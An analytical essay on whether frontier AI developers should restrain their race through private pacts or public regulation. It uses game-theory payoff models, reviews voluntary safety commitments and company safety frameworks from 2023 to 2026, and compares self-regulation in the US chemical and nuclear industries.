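# Private restraint agreements among AI firms versus public regulation

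## Two routes to mutual restraint, and how to judge them

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Some of their leaders believe the race among these companies is dangerous, and a developer that wants the whole field to hold back has two routes. One is a private restraint pact, in which competing developers agree to limit what they build, how fast they build it, or under what safeguards, without a law that requires it. The other is public regulation, in which a legislature or agency sets limits for every developer within its jurisdiction, whether or not the developer agrees. Either route may involve pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, or a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop a kind of work when a set condition is met.

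### The developer's problem

Each developer would accept slower or safer work if its rivals did the same, but none wants to go first. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI. The statement described "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. Axios compared this position to the prisoner's dilemma (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

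Anthropic had already said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company's reason for not stopping alone: a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a six-month pause in training. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, and Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. That may be only part of the explanation, because Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. At least one developer therefore had a reason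 to continue that was unrelated to its rivals.

According to one moral argument, a developer that builds a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and whoever creates such a risk ordinarily ought to reduce it. The developer may answer that stopping alone would not reduce the risk, because a less careful rival would take the lead. If that is true, it excuses the developer from stopping alone. But a firm that says it would stop if the others did has conceded that general restraint would be better, and it is one of the few parties able to bring that about, so it ought to try. This duty requires serious effort but not success, and a developer that publicly calls for restraint and then obstructs every workable scheme has not met it.

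The excuse deserves some suspicion, since a leader may be able to slow down more than it admits. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled two rival countries, with the follower six months behind. In the model, the follower needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. The numbers are illustrative and concern states, but they are evidence against the idea that any slowing forfeits the race. A developer therefore has a duty to seek mutual restraint in addition to whatever it can safely do alone. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note critics' warning that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A self-interested motive does not make restraint a bad idea, but it is a good reason to examine closely the form a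 developer proposes.

A developer might fulfil the duty in three ways. It can join a pact, help build a self-regulatory organisation, or campaign for law that binds it along with its rivals. A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry sets up or runs to write and apply rules for its members, with or without oversight by a public agency. Campaigning probably requires the least sacrifice, because a company can lobby for a statute and keep racing in the meantime. It is stronger evidence of good faith when the company backs a specific bill that would constrain its own work.

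### Two games

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is an early and thorough treatment of this problem, though Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had published a formal model of an AI race three years before. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, asked what would make it rational for AI companies to cooperate, by which they meant maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit while competing on everything else.

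Askell and colleagues describe a race to the bottom that begins when one company cuts its safety work to gain speed. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals' places, so they cut too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not usually behave this way. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the "bottom" in older industries to a level most people can accept.

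Two games describe the possibilities. Game theorists label the four payoffs T for temptation (racing while the rival holds back), R for reward (both hold back), P for punishment (both race) and S for the sucker's payoff (holding back alone). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm races, its rival holds back | T | 5 | 2 |
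| Both hold back | R | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | P | 1 | 1 |
| The firm holds back, its rival races | S | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a firm a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, a firm does best by doing what its rival does, so either mutual restraint or mutual racing can last.

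Trust can make restraint rational in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the probability a firm assigns to its rival holding back. Askell and colleagues treat holding back as rational when qR + (1−q)S is greater than qT + (1−q)P. With the assurance payoffs, this is true for any q above one half, but with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs it is true for no q, so the payoffs themselves have to change. Askell and colleagues accordingly list five things that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from holding back when rivals do not, a smaller gain from exploiting a rival's restraint, and a worse outcome when everyone races.

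Anthropic's offer suggests that the developers are in an assurance game, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want to race even after its rivals had verifiably stopped. But the offer is weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by persuading its rivals to stop. Fudenberg and Koh derive the game from the danger. In their model, two profit-seeking firms each choose a speed of development, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed, slower rate g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β.

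The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, roughly a disaster rate that summarises the danger of racing. Below (1−g)(α−β), firms that start level at the safety threshold will not pace permanently. Above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between the two cutoffs either can be an equilibrium, and both firms would prefer pacing. One of their examples has g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and a hazard of 0.9. If a firm slightly in the lead faces a rival determined to race, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once. That difference of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going. These firms count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they gave any weight to the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

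Mutual restraint may not be in the firms' common interest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for one round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so two firms do better if both race (P) than if both hold back (R). Game theorists call this Deadlock. It becomes a dilemma only when payoffs are counted over the whole race and the maximum private risk in the model exceeds about 13 per cent. Executives who put their own risk below such a threshold have no selfish reason to sign a pact, however great the danger to the public, which leaves law as the only route.

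### Patience, outsiders and fines

In a single round, neither firm can retaliate. Suppose instead that the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma meet repeatedly, under a pact in which each holds back until the other races, then punishes it by racing in every later round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a firm gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. It is low when the firm is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

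A firm that keeps the pact earns 3 in every round, worth R/(1−δ) in all. A firm that breaks it earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, worth T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping the pact pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5.

Meeting this condition makes the pact possible but doesn't guarantee it. If δ = 0.75, two firms that keep the pact average 3 each per round, a firm that races against a keeper averages 2, two that race from the start average 1 each, and a keeper that meets a racer averages 0.75. These payoffs have the same order as in an assurance game, a similarity that Askell and colleagues also point out for the repeated dilemma, so each firm still needs enough confidence that the other will keep the pact.

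Developers that have not joined the pact make mutual restraint worth less, because they take customers from members and some of the danger remains. If R falls to 2 and the rest stays fixed, the threshold rises to (5−2)/(5−1) = 0.75. But if these outsiders cut T, R and P by 1 each, the threshold would stay at 0.5. Outsiders weaken a pact when they hurt restrained firms more than racing firms, which seems more likely, since a racing firm at least keeps up with them.

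A law changes the payoffs of a single round. If an agency detects racing with probability p and imposes a fine F, a firm that races while its rival holds back has an expected payoff of T − pF. The law deters this when pF is at least T−R = 2, so a detection chance of 0.2 requires a fine of at least 10, five times what the firm gains by racing. If the rival races, an expected fine of P−S = 1 is enough. Any fine above 10 therefore makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, so the firm doesn't need to trust its rival. But a law has outsiders too, and if foreign competitors push R down to 2, the fine must be at least 15 at the same detection chance.

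### What the payoffs leave out

Both calculations assume that somebody notices a breach, and the pact calculation assumes that rivals notice at once. If k rounds pass first, the cheating firm collects 5 in each of them and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. A delay of two rounds raises the threshold to 0.71, and four rounds raise it to 0.84. AI companies can hide progress for a while because they use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the lag between internal development and release is short enough. Otherwise, a firm can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. They suggest that outside evaluators stationed within the companies would shorten the lag. Even these evaluators may struggle to identify a breach. Askell and colleagues concede that cooperation comes in degrees, that a vague agreement doesn't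 clearly define a violation, and that a company may under-invest in safety without meaning to.

Retaliation and fines are less reliable deterrents when a breach could be catastrophic. The threat of retaliation restrains a firm only if there are later rounds, and Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a one-shot game. If a breach is catastrophic enough to end the game, nobody remains to retaliate or collect a fine. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so it will tend to underweight losses beyond that sum. These problems favour checks before a model exists over penalties after it has done harm, under both private agreements and public regulation.

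The payoffs also stay constant, though real payoffs change over time. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret breakout would need to reach the frozen frontier. Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. With Gan's illustrative numbers, voluntary cooperation between two countries lasts until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

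The opposite error is also possible. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that existing models mostly assume the winner takes all, although advanced AI may support several products side by side. If it does, the payoff for racing alone is smaller than in the usual examples, and restraint is easier.

### Five criteria

The model suggests some of what to look for in a real arrangement, and politics supplies the rest.

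- Coverage is the share of the relevant developers, and of the dangerous work, that an arrangement binds. The outsiders may be domestic firms that declined to join, foreign firms, or publishers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can run or alter.
- Enforceability is the chance that others detect a breach, and soon, together with their power to make it cost more than it gains.
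- Legitimacy and accountability concern who sets the limits, by what right, and to whom they answer. Subscribers who sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down objected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, that it "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", though they too wanted development to slow.
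- Speed and adaptability are how soon an arrangement can start and how easily its rules can change as the technology does.
- Effect on later law is what private action does to the prospects of public action. It may give legislators tested rules to adopt, or it may forestall them, removing the public demand for a law and so preventing or delaying it.

The criteria conflict. A statute can impose heavier penalties than any pact, but Askell and colleagues warn that slow, reactive regulation may not cope with AI, that regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and that companies can move abroad. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation institute, that the length of software task AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times while a rule took two years to pass. A pact can in principle start sooner,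 but its members choose both the limits and the penalties without giving a vote to the people who bear the risk.

### Using both routes

The two routes can be combined through co-regulation, in which law sets duties and industry helps to write or check the detailed rules. The worked payoffs show why this might work when neither route would alone. If the detection chance stays at 0.2 and the fine is only 4, a firm expects to lose 0.8 in each round in which it races, well short of the 2 needed to deter a breach in a single round. Within a repeated pact, however, the same fine lowers the required discount factor from 0.5 to (T−R−pF)/(T−P) = 0.3. Askell and colleagues describe a similar real case, the American nuclear operators' own inspection body, which may owe its good reputation to the backing of a public regulator.

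Amodei combines the two routes in his plan of September 2026. Anthropic first commits unilaterally to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and he asks governments to require this of other frontier companies. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He says this will require government support where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's initial commitment provides the verification that an agreement between companies or a law would need.

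The companies disagree about how much law the middle step requires. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that his company need not wait for an exemption or for legislation. Lawyers were still debating whether special protection was needed in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question to contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Felstead holds that a statute requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem. If the companies do need an exemption, a pact cannot begin until Congress or the agencies act, and it loses much of its supposed speed advantage over regulation.

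## Voluntary commitments and company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023. These promises are weaker than a private restraint pact because each company makes them to a government or the public, and its rivals have no agreed way to punish a breach. But many of the companies that made them are now discussing joint restraint, and their three-year record shows how they treat limits that no law imposes.

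### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. These commitments are separate from the White House accord of September 2026. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups them under safety, security and public trust. The companies said they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models can and cannot do, study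 risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

The commitments did not limit how capable a model could become or how fast a company could build it. The companies promised to start immediately and continue until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House did not create a way to monitor compliance or a penalty for falling short. The initial July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, which excluded GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

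The British and South Korean governments obtained a stronger promise at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included all seven companies that had signed at the White House in July 2023, along with Cohere and IBM from the September group. The newcomers were xAI, Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company would explain in its framework how it measures severe risks, what threshold would make them intolerable, and how it would stay below that threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy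 a model or system at all".

However, each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories' approaches to all eight Seoul commitments could also "evolve", provided the companies published their reasons.

A signatory that broke its word risked little beyond bad publicity. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had already agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. When the Seoul deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met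 their commitments.

Compliance later improved. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had still not published one, nor had 01.AI and MiniMax, which signed after the summit. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

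### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice and has a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members voluntarily share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how this works, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members disclose.

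Shared information could help sustain a pact by building trust and exposing breaches sooner, but the Forum cannot change what a company gains by racing. It cannot inspect members, delay models or impose fines, and it has no authority over non-members such as xAI. Felstead considers it useful for agreeing on broad principles, communicating jointly about policy and sharing some information, but he looks to direct agreements between companies for binding commitments.

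### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues tested whether the sixteen White House signatories had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

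Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed how much the companies had promised. They scored the text of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, from current harms to governance, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The grades follow the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4 and a D is worth 1.

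| Assessment | What it measures | Sample | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept the White House commitments | 16 companies | 53% | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content of safety frameworks | 12 companies | 19% (median 18%) | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic) |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practice in general | 9 companies | 1.27 | 0.33 (Mistral) to 2.66 (Anthropic) |

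Among the White House promises, the companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero in the main count, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI scored 67 per cent. The average is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract but 23 per cent in its detailed results, where Palantir receives full marks instead of zero. The second-lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

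The best score was 92 per cent, for marking AI-generated content, partly because half of the companies made no image or audio models and received most of their points by default. The other half still averaged 84 per cent. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The companies generally left much more evidence of keeping promises that suited their business than of keeping promises that required costly work customers would not see.

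Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other signatories. Most of this gap probably reflects the kind of company that joins, since members are large developers with more to report, so it does not show that membership improves behaviour. Wang and colleagues also awarded one of the 30 points largely for belonging to the Forum, but that can account for only about 3 percentage points of the gap.

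The frameworks were vaguest about restraint. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision. SaferAI's standard is deliberately demanding, and the group had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. But a company that combined the best provisions from all the frameworks would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. Many of the commitments missing from a typical framework therefore already appeared in another company's.

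Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both December 2025 and July 2026, only Meta improved, while OpenAI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), xAI and DeepSeek did worse. In July, no company got higher than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, and six of the nine failed. The institute campaigns on this issue and organised the 2023 pause letter, but its outside panel assigns the grades.

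### What public disclosures cannot show

A zero from Wang and colleagues means they found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent but secret security gets the same score as one with no security. Secrecy can be reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores also don't show whether a promise changed anything, because a company may get credit for work it would have done regardless.

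Written frameworks have the opposite problem, since a company can promise more than it does. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a published summary of a model's properties and test results), although it had committed to share its evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also gave credit for having a threshold or an audit, whatever its quality, so a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model could still earn points. Rankings also depend on what is measured. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study because Meta's framework contained firmer wording, but well behind it in the AI Safety Index.

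Better scoring of public documents would not solve these problems. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that reviewers assess companies from the inside. It warns that a reviewer who grades each broad commitment directly must rely heavily on interpretation. Reviewers could instead turn the commitments into specific controls, as auditors do in finance, and then check whether the company follows them.

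### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outran the safety work.

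Anthropic amended the policy three times before 2026. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter cycle had led staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. It also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one. In May 2025 it narrowed the group of company insiders it would secure its models against. Some of these changes loosened the policy and others tightened it, but the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards remained.

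Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic declines to commit to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. Its commitments to delay now apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

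If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will continue this delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument, it will delay until its safeguards match or exceed theirs. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

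The policy contains no promise to delay in the remaining case, where rivals are close behind and at least one has weak safeguards. This is when a race is most dangerous and when the 2023 promise would have mattered most.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

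Under Version 3.0, Anthropic also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outsiders review each year whether it followed its own procedures. Outsiders must also review the risk report when it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. These provisions make the company's reasoning easier to check, but they don't require it to stop.

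The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that they ask why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic cannot. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the industry's retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

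Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is fair, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company already had powerful competitors and made the promise anyway. The company also acknowledged that no developer had yet paused while others raced ahead. It therefore withdrew the promise because it expected pausing to do too much harm, before anyone could find out whether it would have paused. Still, if a company would not keep an unconditional promise, it is better to admit this early than to let governments and rivals rely on it. The critics' complaint is strongest against the 2023 promise, which Anthropic presented as a limit on its own conduct regardless of what others did.

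### Safeguards that depend on rivals

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four cited conditions that depend on competitors. Stelling and colleagues had earlier observed that several developers measure the risk of their models relative to competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. For example, if two companies each promise to add no more risk than their least careful rival already does, both can cut their safeguards after a third company does so without breaking that promise.

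Anthropic's version is less permissive, because the company plans to carry out some measures regardless of what its rivals do. But a single careless competitor releases it from the commitment to match the others. If five competitors matter and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of producing convincing evidence of safety, the chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to judge whether the conditions apply, and a conditional promise can support mutual restraint only if companies can see what their rivals are doing.

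### Promises that the promiser can rewrite

By 26 May 2026, Anthropic had issued eight versions of its safety policy, four of them since February. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. No government, rival or member of the public has to agree. The company publishes each new version with a record of changes, from which outsiders learned which commitments it had dropped.

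xAI's case is harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capability. xAI published its final framework in August without them. Since the thresholds were only in a draft, removing them was not strictly a breach, but they disappeared just when they would have applied.

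Developers need to revise their policies, because a rule written in 2023 may test for the wrong danger in 2026. But it is hard to tell whether a company is correcting its policy or retreating from it. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies explain their changes, which lets outsiders judge the changes but not stop them. Anthropic explained its changes in detail, yet informed readers still disagree about whether it broke its word.

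Companies' voluntary promises have helped bring about regulation in at least some places, not just forestalled it. GovAI describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California can now fine developers up to $1 million for violating their safety frameworks, though developers still write these frameworks themselves. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic writes that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate.

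## Industry self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

Companies might keep their safety promises more reliably in an industry body than on their own, because a member that cut its safeguards would have to answer to its competitors. American chemical companies and nuclear utilities each tried this after a disaster damaged their whole industry's reputation. In the chemical programme's first decade, members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies. The nuclear body has a much better reputation, though its effect is harder to measure.

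### Responsible Care

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public in the United States with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies' accidents also hurt careful ones. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, created Responsible Care, a health, safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

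The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures and staff but not results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to check it.

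The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote. Antitrust law also often restricts the penalties competitors can agree to impose on one another. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In terms of the first section's payoff model, the chance of detection and the fine were both close to zero.

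### Members and non-members

Supporters of Responsible Care expected it to work without penalties because chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers would absorb new values, and companies would learn cleaner methods from each other. Sceptics expected companies to join for the sake of their reputation and then do little.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the normal emissions of a plant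 based on its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

Even after this adjustment, members were dirtier than non-members to begin with. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in the dirtier branches of the industry. Their scores then improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of non-members, a small gap equal to about a ninth of the standard deviation of the yearly changes. The difference is clearer in total emissions, where non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members by about 2. Counted by plant instead of by company, the increases were about 13 and 6 points.

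The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is weak. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, the estimated effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not noticeably help. Many plants did become cleaner, and the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But Lenox told a student newspaper that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

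King and Lenox explain the result by adverse selection and moral hazard. Under adverse selection, the companies with the most to hide gain the most from looking respectable, so they join unless somebody keeps them out. Under moral hazard, a member under less public pressure can adopt the programme on paper and skip the costly work. The association imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, so membership in 1990 mostly reflects who already belonged to the association. Better evidence of adverse selection comes from the companies that joined between 1991 and 1996, which were also dirtier for their size and branch than the companies that stayed out.

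If dirtier companies are more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members may make the programme look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version of their work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, including its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey can therefore help isolate the effect of membership on pollution in Louisiana.

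The study found that plants owned by members emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The method assumes that pressure at one plant has no direct effect on another. The estimate would understate the programme's harm if Dow spread cleaner methods from New Jersey to Louisiana, and overstate it if Dow moved dirty production there. The earlier version of the study, with a smaller sample, found an increase of only 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee, and only in some of its calculations. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

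### Outside certification

The industry changed the programme after this criticism. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every participant needed certification from an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

Certification makes it harder for a company to adopt the programme only on paper. It does not by itself create an emissions target or a penalty, so a company with good procedures might still pass while polluting heavily. The two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they cannot settle whether certification helped. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their warning to programmes without certification. King later wrote that a federal report said his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise" (Tuck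 School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). He had a stake in that claim, but he had also been one of the programme's leading critics.

### How the nuclear operators police each other

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Less than six months later, industry leaders formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard history, is named for how the utilities saw their position. An accident at one plant could close them all, so each had a reason to care how the others ran theirs. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, notes that INPO does not advocate for the industry. The chemical makers' association, by contrast, began as a defence against unwelcome regulation.

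INPO's work begins with inspecting plants against performance criteria that the utilities helped write and committed to meeting. It has about 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). In 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years (Oil & Gas Journal, *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*). Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

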